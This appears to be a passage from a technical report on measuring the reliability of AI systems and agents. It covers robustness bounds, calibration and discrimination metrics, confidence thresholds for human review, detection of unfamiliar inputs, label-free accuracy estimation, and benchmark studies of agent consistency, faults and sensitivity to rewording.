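Accepting a higher loss at the start can make a system less fragile. Let ε be the amount by which τ exceeds the lowest average loss achievable on the original sample. Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the loss in deployment can exceed that of the best decision for the new data. The part of this limit that depends on ε is k × distance + ε.

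Suppose one system has ε = 0 and k = 1.0, and another has ε = 0.5 and k = 0.6. At a distance of 1, this part of the limit is 1.0 for the first system and 1.1 for the second. At a distance of 2, it is 2.0 for the first and 1.7 for the second. The second system, which is less fragile, has the better guarantee only if the new data are more than 1.25 units away, so the assessor needs a rough idea of how large the shift will be.

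The proof also requires the loss to change gradually with the input. A count of right and wrong answers doesn't meet this requirement, because it jumps when a case crosses the boundary between the two. Li and colleagues apply the theory to decisions about how much stock to order, where the cost changes gradually with demand. Quoting a fragility constant as a forecast of a language model's error rate would be premature.

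### Whether the distance predicts ordinary failures

A lower bound on the minimum perturbation guarantees that no smaller change can cause an error, whether the change is an accident or an attack. But ordinary changes are usually much larger than the distances anyone can certify. Adding 0.05 to every value in a 224 by 224 photograph makes it slightly brighter, and this change has a length of 19.4. The certified radius in the panda example was 1.1, so the proof does not cover the brighter photograph.

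The distance may still help predict failures beyond the certified radius. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) states that a greater distance to the nearest error provably makes a classifier more robust to random noise. Ford and colleagues found that a model trained for worst-case changes averaged 80.9% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 76.3% for an ordinary model. Faint changes also cause errors without an attacker. One classifier's accuracy on very noisy ImageNet photographs fell from 57% to 10% after the photographs were saved as compressed files, although a person can hardly see the difference.

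*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared worst-case and random changes directly, using 229 models. The table shows three versions of one CIFAR-10 classifier. The random noise changes each value by up to 0.03 or 0.12. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's results and count every image the model got wrong without noise as an error.

| Training | Worst-case accuracy | Accuracy, mild noise | Accuracy, strong noise |
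|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| With random noise | 0% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| For worst-case changes | 46.3% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

The model with the highest worst-case accuracy performs best under strong noise but worst under mild noise, where standard accuracy matters more. Worst-case accuracy also doesn't distinguish between the first two models, which differ by 22 points under strong noise. An assessor who knows how much noise to expect would learn more by adding that much noise and counting the errors.

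The distance can be misleading for changes that don't resemble noise. In the tests by Ford and colleagues, the model that did better on corrupted images overall was right on only 55% of images with the most severe change in contrast, against 86% for the ordinary model. In the thickest fog, the figures were 44% and 77%. Fog changes many pixel values but leaves the object recognisable, and a measure based on pixel values doesn't reflect this.

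Models can also fail under natural shifts because they rely on shortcuts. For example, a classifier that relies on the background of a photograph may withstand every faint change to the pixels and still fail when the object appears somewhere new. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) compares 20 models trained for worst-case changes with ordinary ones. The models trained for worst-case changes lost more accuracy on shifts that broke spurious correlations, even after allowing for their lower standard accuracy, but not on shifts that left those correlations intact.

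*RobustBench* reports a clear positive correlation between worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on shifted versions of it. This suggests that models would rank similarly by worst-case accuracy on somewhat different photographs. It doesn't show that the higher-ranked models make fewer ordinary errors on those photographs.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls training for the worst case overly conservative and proposes requiring robustness to most changes instead of all. An assessor can measure this as the share of correctly classified images that the model still classifies correctly under at least 99% of random variations. For the ordinary model in the table, this share was 89.8% under mild noise, although the model's worst-case accuracy was zero. The share is closer than worst-case accuracy to what a user would experience, if the random variations resemble those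 in use.

That condition does not hold when people choose the changes. A customer who wants an undeserved refund can keep rewording the request until the agent pays, so the shop should treat a failure that takes only a small change to trigger as a serious defect, even if no ordinary customer has triggered it. A slide scanner is unlikely to produce the one pattern of noise that hides a tumour, so the pathology buyer can give more weight to the random test.

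## Checking whether confidence warns of errors

Finding the distance to the nearest failure takes a search or a proof for each case. A confidence score takes much less work, since most systems can produce one with every answer. A classifier gives each category a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. For a language model, a developer can average the probabilities of the words in the answer or ask the model how sure it is. If most errors came with low confidence, the online shop could pass the uncertain requests to staff and let its refund agent decide the rest alone.

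### Calibration and discrimination

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions at 80% confidence, of which 80 should be right. They measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). The assessor sorts the answers into bins by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and computes:

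ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Calibration describes groups of answers. To pick out individual errors, a system needs discrimination, the ability of its confidence scores to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, which the mammogram study used to rank malignant tumours above benign ones. AUC is short for the area under the ROC curve. An assessor draws this curve by lowering a threshold on confidence and plotting the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, give an equivalent formula for one right and one wrong answer drawn at random:

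AUC = P(the right answer has the higher confidence) + ½ × P(both have the same confidence)

The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between confidence, c, and outcome, y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 ÷ n) × sum of (c − y)² over all n answers

Lower is better for the ECE and the Brier score, and higher is better for the AUC. Suppose three versions of the refund agent each decide 100 requests and get 70 right, but assign confidence differently.

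| How the agent assigns confidence | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 60% for each right answer, 50% for each wrong one | 0.43 | 1 | 0.187 |
| 90% for 60 answers (54 right), 40% for the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

An agent that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help identify errors because it is the same for every answer. A threshold of 55% would separate every error from the right answers for an agent that states 60% when it is right and 50% when it is wrong, even though that agent is badly calibrated.

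Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, split the Brier score into parts that show which problem a system has:

Brier score = squared calibration error − resolution + p × (1 − p)

Here p is overall accuracy, and resolution measures how much accuracy varies between confidence levels. For the agent that states 60% or 50%, the sum is 0.187 − 0.21 + 0.21, so its whole score comes from poor calibration. A developer could correct this by replacing 60% with 100% and 50% with 0%, but no such replacement would help the agent that always states 70%.

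A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. The developer chooses the number using held-out labelled data. Guo and colleagues found that modern image classifiers tended to be overconfident and that temperature scaling worked well on most of their datasets. Rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order doesn't change the AUC, so *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUC to compare types of confidence score that have different scales.

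### What real confidence scores can detect

Alves and Vermeersch compared several confidence scores for a small language model, a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. The model answered 10,705 questions, 81% correctly. One score came from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state after each answer. They trained the classifier on about 75,000 answers already graded as right or wrong. The last column shows how many answers the model could give without review if 95% of those had to be right.

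| Confidence score | ECE | AUC | Answers without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states its own confidence | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0% |
| Model grades its answer in a separate step | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Average probability of the answer's words | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Trained classifier | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% |

An assessor who chose by ECE alone would pick one of the two least useful scores. The model's stated confidence took only eight values, mostly close to its overall accuracy, so it was much like the agent that always states 70%. The trained classifier was too cautious, but rescaling cut its ECE to 0.006. Even the AUC understates the differences in the last column, because it averages over all thresholds, while meeting a high accuracy target depends only on the highest-scoring answers.

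These results come from one small model, and nearly all the questions came with a passage containing the answer. On the 164 that did not, the trained classifier had an AUC of only 0.62, and the sample was too small to show whether it performed better or worse than the model's own grading.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) report that published AUCs for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%.

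Discrimination can't be measured without errors, so it is hard to measure in a very accurate system. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports an AUC only for models with at least five right and five wrong answers. On one set of exam questions, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made too few mistakes to qualify. Assessing such models requires harder questions or many more of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the same three metrics for agents.

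### Handing uncertain cases to a person

Alves and Vermeersch's classifier reached the 95% target with a threshold of 0.53. Suppose the refund agent had a confidence score that worked equally well, and the shop received 10,000 requests. The agent would decide 6,210 of them alone and get about 310 wrong. Staff would handle the other 3,790, including about 1,600 of the 1,900 that the agent would have gotten wrong. If staff corrected all of those errors, the overall error rate would fall from 19% to 3.1%. The error rate would still be 5% for requests the agent decided alone.

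The shop can also set the threshold by cost. Suppose a wrong decision costs it $50 on average and a review costs $5. At confidence c, letting the agent decide has an expected cost of (1 − c) × $50, which is less than $5 when c is above 0.9. Brom and Weigang prove that a threshold of 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error) gives the lowest expected cost if the system is well calibrated. If the agent is overconfident, this threshold would let through too many errors.

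If the shop instead wants to promise a certain accuracy, it can take the lowest threshold that reached that accuracy on a labelled sample, but the threshold may have done so by luck. In Brom and Weigang's tests of models that choose between listed options, the promise did not hold in 147 of 190 evaluations when thresholds were set this way. It held in all 190 with a method called Learn then Test, which starts from the strictest threshold and lowers it only while a statistical test can rule out an accuracy below the target. Such a test requires labelled cases, and under a similar rule at least 58 must pass the threshold, all answered correctly, to support a promise of 95% accuracy. A promise of 99% requires at least 298.

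The guarantee also holds only for cases like those in the sample. Brom and Weigang set a threshold on English text for Jev, a commercial model, and then tested it on 51 other combinations of language and region. Accuracy met the guaranteed 95% in only eight of them. Ordinary typing errors could also push accuracy below the guaranteed level. Alves and Vermeersch tried their classifier on six new sets of questions, where the language model's accuracy was 65%. The AUC held up fairly well, at 0.83, but with a threshold of 0.5, accuracy among the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. Even when they used the correct answers to choose a new threshold, the model could handle only 20.7% of the questions alone at 95% accuracy. A shop that adds Spanish to its service should therefore reset the threshold using labelled Spanish requests.

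### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data, so developers add detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) assesses the ability to detect such inputs separately from calibration. The simplest detector flags an input if the classifier's highest probability is low. Others measure how far the input is from the training examples in the network's internal representation.

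Researchers test a detector on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses two common metrics, AUC and FPR95. AUC measures how often the detector ranks a familiar input above an unfamiliar one. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs.

Suppose 100 of the shop's 10,000 messages concern gift vouchers, which were absent from the agent's training data, and the detector's FPR95 is 50%. The detector flags 50 of the voucher messages and 495 of the other 9,900. Only about one in 11 flagged messages is unfamiliar, and half the voucher messages go unflagged.

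The result depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers choose. The tests in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* include handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, which look nothing like the ImageNet photographs used for training. Slides from a new hospital or photographs from a new camera differ much less from the training data. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) finds that the best detectors have an AUC of 0.85 to 0.87 on large shifts. On ImageNetV2, a re-collected version of ImageNet, most score between 0.54 and 0.59, barely better than guessing.

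Realistic shifts can also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested seven common detectors under covariate shift. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, they also accepted 77% to 85% of unfamiliar ones on average. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detectors on 56 models and finds that a detector that works well on one kind of shift may be unreliable on another. The detectors generally did worst on unfamiliar images close to the training data. In *AOE* (2026), however, the simple detector based on the highest probability did slightly worse on the "far" test sets than on the "near" ones for one set of photographs.

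A good detector would still miss some errors, because a system can be wrong about inputs that look ordinary, such as the chest X-rays without a tube.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

After a system goes into use, its operator usually has plenty of new cases but few labels for them. Several methods can still estimate the system's overall accuracy on these cases, using the new inputs and an older labelled test set.

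The simplest estimate of accuracy on new requests is the agent's average confidence. If the refund agent's confidence averages 88% on this week's requests, the estimate is 88% accuracy. This assumes that the agent is well calibrated on the new requests, which calibration on old data doesn't ensure. A slightly better method subtracts the fall in average confidence from accuracy on the old test set. If the agent was 90% accurate on that set with 95% average confidence, the estimate is 90% − (95% − 88%) = 83%. This method allows for overconfidence but assumes that the agent is equally overconfident on old and new requests.

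Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a threshold instead. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has three steps:

1. Measure accuracy on the old labelled cases, say 900 right out of 1,000.
2. Find the confidence level that exactly 900 of those cases exceed, say 0.62.
3. Count the new cases above 0.62. If 8,100 of 10,000 exceed it, the estimate is 81%.

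The number of cases above the threshold has to match the number the system got right, but they don't have to be the same cases. The method assumes that the two numbers would still match at the same threshold on the new data. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points, after temperature scaling. In the last two rows, the new data contain kinds of animal or object that were missing from the training examples of the same category.

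| New data | Average confidence | Fall in confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images, new times and regions | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews, new reviewers | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate in all five rows, but with an error of 11 to 18 points, it would be of little use to an operator deciding whether to switch a system off.

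Garg and colleagues also prove that no method of estimating accuracy can work for every shift. Even someone with complete knowledge of the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data would have to assume something about what had changed. Suppose half the patients at one hospital have cancer and half have benign tumours, and a classifier flags 90% of the cancers and 30% of the benign tumours. It is right 80% of the time and flags 60% of patients. At a new hospital it flags only 42%, and two different shifts could produce that same output. If cancer is rarer there but both kinds of tumour look the same as before (label shift), 20% of the patients have cancer and accuracy is 74%. If flagged patients are as likely to have cancer as before, and so are unflagged ones (covariate shift), accuracy is about 82%.

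### Agreement between models

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, build on the finding of Miller and colleagues that shifted accuracy often follows standard accuracy along a straight line. Fitting that line normally takes labelled shifted data. Baek and colleagues noticed that the agreement between two neural networks, meaning the share of cases on which they give the same answer, tends to follow almost the same line. Agreement can be counted without labels, so they estimate accuracy as follows:

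1. Collect several neural networks for the same task and measure the standard accuracy of each.
2. For every pair, measure agreement on the old data and on the new data.
3. Rescale these figures with the probit function and fit a straight line from old agreement to new agreement.
4. Apply that line to a network's standard accuracy to estimate its shifted accuracy.

For a model with 76% standard accuracy, the line fitted to agreement predicts about 66% accuracy on ImageNetV2, and the line fitted to real accuracies predicts 64%. The agreement-based estimate is close, and it shows a loss of 10 points or more on a shift that most detectors of unfamiliar inputs could barely detect.

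The method assumes that accuracy and agreement follow the same line. An assessor can check part of this without labels, by seeing whether the agreements lie on a line. On datasets where they did, a refined version of the method was usually off by about 2 points or less, though by 3.9 on one. Its average error was about 5 points on the tissue slides and wildlife photographs, where the agreements didn't lie on a line, compared with 12 for ATC. The matching lines appeared only for neural networks. A buyer with a single model also needs others to compare it with. Saved copies from one training run can serve, though the estimates are then less accurate.

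### Where the estimates break down

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they computed the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the models' real accuracy, and counted the method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7. A negative correlation means that the method tended to rank worse models above better ones.

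The four methods that did best overall were ATC, agreement, neighbourhood invariance (NI) and COTT. NI checks whether a model's answers stay the same when the inputs change slightly. COTT compares the model's predictions on the new data with the label frequencies in the old data.

| New data | ATC | NI | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, edited photographs | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
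| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Wildlife, new cameras | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Faces, worst group | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 |
| Datasets with a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 29 | 15 of 27 | 20 of 29 | 18 of 29 |

Most methods did well on edited photographs, which earlier studies had mainly used. They did worst on groups for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as the blond men in the face photographs. Models often labelled these men as not blond, with high confidence. Models that share a shortcut can also agree on a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues then predicted accuracy separately for each category of another dataset, which had no strong shortcut, and most of the correlations they reported stayed high. They conclude that spurious correlations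 play a key part in the failures.

A method can rank models badly even when its estimates are fairly accurate. *ODP-Bench* found that agreement ranked models very poorly on the tissue slides, although Baek and colleagues had found an average error of only 5.5 points with a different set of models. Poor ranking matters more to a buyer choosing between systems than to an operator monitoring one system, who mostly needs a close estimate.

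### Separating population changes from data faults

New data can also look different because they were recorded wrongly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. If recorded listening falls sharply, people may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or the software may have failed to match some users with their listening records and recorded zeros for them, in which case those users are no more likely to leave than before.

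Existing methods usually assume either that the population has changed or that the data are faulty. Importance weighting, which suits a change in the population, gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones. Optimal transport, which suits a data fault, matches new cases to old ones and carries over the old labels. Leest and colleagues used both to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines the share of predicted departures that are right with the share of real departures found. When only listening habits changed, the average error was 0.01 for importance weighting and 0.41 for optimal transport. When only the records were faulty, it was 0.16 for importance weighting and 0.05 for optimal transport. With both changes at once, both methods did worse than assuming that the score had stayed the same.

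Their own method tests the model on old labelled data after reproducing both kinds of change:

1. Use the data system's own logs to identify faults, such as failed matches, outdated records or a new software version.
2. Introduce the same faults into the old data. If 60% of ages are now missing, delete ages at that rate and fill the gaps as the live system does.
3. Reweight the old cases to resemble the current population, using only information that the faults have not affected.
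4. Run the model on the result and compare its answers with the known labels.

Rerunning the test with one fault removed gives an estimate of how much fixing that fault would help. In one week of the streaming example, a fault that affected many user profiles did little harm, while a change in how the system recorded payment types did more.

On twelve public datasets with missing values, the method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting and 3.4 for assuming no change. The method usually did best on the other data too, but for loan defaults with missing values, assuming no change gave a better estimate of the F1 score. The researchers created all the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, assumed that the operator had identified every one. When they introduced four faults at once and left some unidentified, the estimates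 got worse.

The method also missed a sharp fall in the streaming model's performance in the eighth week. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled from the week before, for reasons the researchers could not establish. Labels took 37 days to arrive, so an operator relying on the estimate would have learned of the fall more than a month later. The online shop can find out sooner, because its staff can check a random sample of the agent's decisions every week. If the agent is about 90% accurate, checking 400 decisions gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points, without any assumption about what has changed.

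## Testing agents with repeated runs, rewording and faults

A random sample of the refund agent's decisions shows how often it is right, but not whether it would decide the same request the same way twice. For example, two agents can both succeed 90% of the time, even though Agent A always solves the same nine tasks out of ten and never the tenth, while Agent B solves each task in 90% of its runs.

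A has a 90% chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a randomly chosen task. B's chance is 0.9⁸, or 43%, if its attempts are independent.

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced this measure as pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works, but a shop needs pass^k because each customer gets only one attempt.

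To estimate pass^k, an assessor runs each task n times, counts the successes, c, and works out what share of all possible sets of k runs contain only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If an agent solves a task in four runs out of five, then pass^3 for that task is C(4, 3) ÷ C(5, 3), which is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.8 instead gives 0.51, and this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

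An agent can have a low pass^k because it is weak or because it is erratic. Outcome consistency, the degree to which repeated runs of one task all succeed or all fail, is meant to isolate the second problem. If p is the share of runs of a task that succeed:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. *SEATauBench* (2026) uses a simpler adjustment, dividing pass^k by the average success rate.

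| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight runs | 90% | almost 100% |
| Eight successes in eight runs | 90% | 43% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| Eight successes ÷ average success | 1 | 0.48 |

A's failures are easier to manage, because once staff identify the tasks it can't do, they can take them over. B's failures could occur on any request. But a developer could run B three times and use the majority decision, which would raise its success rate to 97% if the errors are independent. Voting wouldn't help A. The vote would also have to happen before the agent acts, because a refund paid in the first run has already left the shop's account.

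### How much identical runs differ

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely word, runs can differ because of tiny rounding differences, which can arise when the server is handling a different number of requests. An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, so a small difference can grow. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, describes a task on which one model's scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs, although the software started in the same state each time.

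Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyses 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of software problems. An agent's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a real improvement of 2 points takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark, and detecting 1 point takes about 36. A one-point gain from a single run is therefore very weak evidence of a real improvement.

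Recent agents still solve many tasks only some of the time. On *E-Bench* (2026), which requires agents to make exact changes in real products, Kimi-K3 solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 58.8% in all three. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 83.0% and 57.6%. Models also make mistakes on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%.

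### Four dimensions of reliability

The broadest study of these problems is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They surveyed how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries assess reliability, and derived twelve metrics in four dimensions. The best possible score on each metric is 1.

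| Dimension | What the assessor measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Success or failure in repeated runs | average of (2p − 1)² |
| | Kinds of action used | 1 − average difference between two runs (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps that must change to turn one run into another |
| | Cost, time and other resources | exp(−average of standard deviation ÷ mean) |
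| Robustness | Accuracy with faults, with altered tool formats and with reworded tasks (three metrics) | accuracy under the change ÷ original accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and both together (three metrics) | 1 − ECE; AUC; 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation, and severity of violations (two metrics) | combined: 1 − chance of a violation × average severity |

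The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds.

Each agent attempted every task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it. For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors and abbreviations. For the fault test, the researchers used software to make 20% of the agent's tool calls fail at first, with problems such as timeouts and server errors. To test altered formats, they renamed data fields and changed how the tools wrote dates and times, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". After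 each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks are more structured, which makes consistent behaviour easier. They acknowledge that other differences between the benchmarks may also contribute.

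The scores below come from the project's results page for GAIA, Princeton University's *Benchmark*.

| Metric | Range for 15 agents | Most accurate agent | Least accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9–79.2% | 79.2% | 12.9% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58–0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Same kinds of action | 0.71–0.90 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Same order of actions | 0.53–0.79 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Similar use of resources | 0.54–0.77 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
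| Faults | 0.62–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered tool formats | 0.91–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Rewording | 0.66–1.00 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Calibration | 0.38–0.97 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Discrimination | 0.57–0.80 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

### Consistency

The most and least accurate agents have the same outcome consistency, because an agent that fails the same tasks every time is perfectly consistent. Outcome consistency is only partly independent of accuracy, though the researchers describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent with 12.9% accuracy can't score below 0.55, while one with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1.

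Running each task only five times also makes agents look more consistent than they are. A task that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but chance will often produce four or five matching results, so its average score is 0.2. Correcting for this lowers the range on GAIA from 0.58–0.84 to about 0.48–0.80. At the corrected scores, two runs of the same task would have different outcomes 26% of the time for the least consistent agent and 10% for the most consistent ones.

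Across runs, agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Their resource use also varied. On GAIA, its standard deviation between runs was typically 25% to 60% of the average. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

The researchers argue that reliability is worth measuring separately unless accuracy is nearly perfect. They are responding to the objection that a capable enough model will also be reliable. At 99% average success, outcome consistency can't be lower than 0.96, so measuring it adds little. At 79%, the accuracy of the best agent on GAIA, it could be as low as 0.34.

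### Faults and altered formats

Fourteen of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy on GAIA when the researchers injected faults, but the test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published code, the wrapper retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees any error, and these retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of succeeding, in that order. All three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, so the agent sees an error on only about 2% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls has a 19% chance of seeing at least one error. If it saw errors on 20% of calls, the chance would be 89%.

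Most of the injected faults were also easy to recognise, since nine tenths were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or lost connections. The rest returned incomplete, malformed or empty data, which can be more dangerous. For example, an agent that receives an empty order history may conclude that the customer never bought anything. Real faults also tend to cluster, as when a payment service is down for an hour, but the wrapper treats every call separately. The shop should test long outages and missing data as separate conditions.

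Agents also coped well with altered tool formats, but Rabanser and colleagues note that the changes did not include new versions of a tool or a restructured database. The tests also did not combine different kinds of change. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) proposes measuring success at several combinations of rewording level and fault rate, with repeated runs at each, because an agent that handles either problem alone may fail when both occur.

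### Confidence and safety

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on *τ-bench* but got worse on GAIA for some of the newest models. The most accurate agent on GAIA had the lowest AUC, 0.57, so its confidence was little help in identifying its errors. Even on the airline tasks, setting aside the least confident answers, as a company might do to send those requests to staff, helped only with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, and only modestly.

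Recent models broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would be the most direct way for the refund agent to lose money.

### Faulty tasks and other limits

Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore based their main results on the other 26 and compared them with results on all 50. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy for all agents and improved predictability and safety for nearly all.

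Calibration improved the most, because a faulty answer key can make a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. If an agent is 90% confident on each of ten tasks and solves nine, but the key marks two of those nine as wrong, its measured accuracy is 70%, 20 points below its confidence. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. A wrong key can even raise outcome consistency, because an agent that gives the right answer every time then fails every time. Removing the faulty tasks also left only 26, so each accounts for almost 4 points of accuracy, and small differences between agents may be due to chance.

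The researchers acknowledge several other limitations. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They ran each benchmark with only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results), and a different scaffold might change the scores. They relied on a language model to judge safety, and their choice of metrics is partly subjective. A temperature of zero may also make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. An earlier preprint contained a mistake in calculating outcome consistency, so its figures shouldn't be compared with the published ones.

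The study also predates the newest models. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which includes GPT-6 Astra, suggests that consistency depends on the kind of task as well as the model. GPT-6 Astra solved each "stop" task either in all three attempts or in none. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on "stop" tasks and steadier on "go" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse pattern. An assessor can't assume that an agent that looks up orders consistently will also refuse refunds consistently.

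### The dispute over rewording

The agents differed more in how well they handled rewording than in how well they handled faults or altered formats. On GAIA, rewording cost one agent with 68.5% accuracy about 16 points, leaving it with 77% of its original accuracy, while another agent with 34.4% accuracy lost nothing. The effect was smaller on the airline tasks for most recent models.

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) cites researcher Armen Aghajanyan's observation that writing answer options as "(A)" instead of "A" raised a model's score on a set of exam questions by 6 to 10 points. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two small models' accuracy on school science questions was 6 to 10 points lower when the questions were paraphrased.

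Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to rewording comes from the grading. Many multiple-choice tests take the listed option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, without having it write one. If rewording the prompt changes how the model would phrase its answer, these probabilities may no longer reflect what it would have answered. Other graders search for an exact string and miss correct answers that are worded differently.

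Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions around each question. They graded the results both in the usual way and with a second language model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. With the usual grading, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language-model judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's results, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 values. It may be a misprint for 1.7.)

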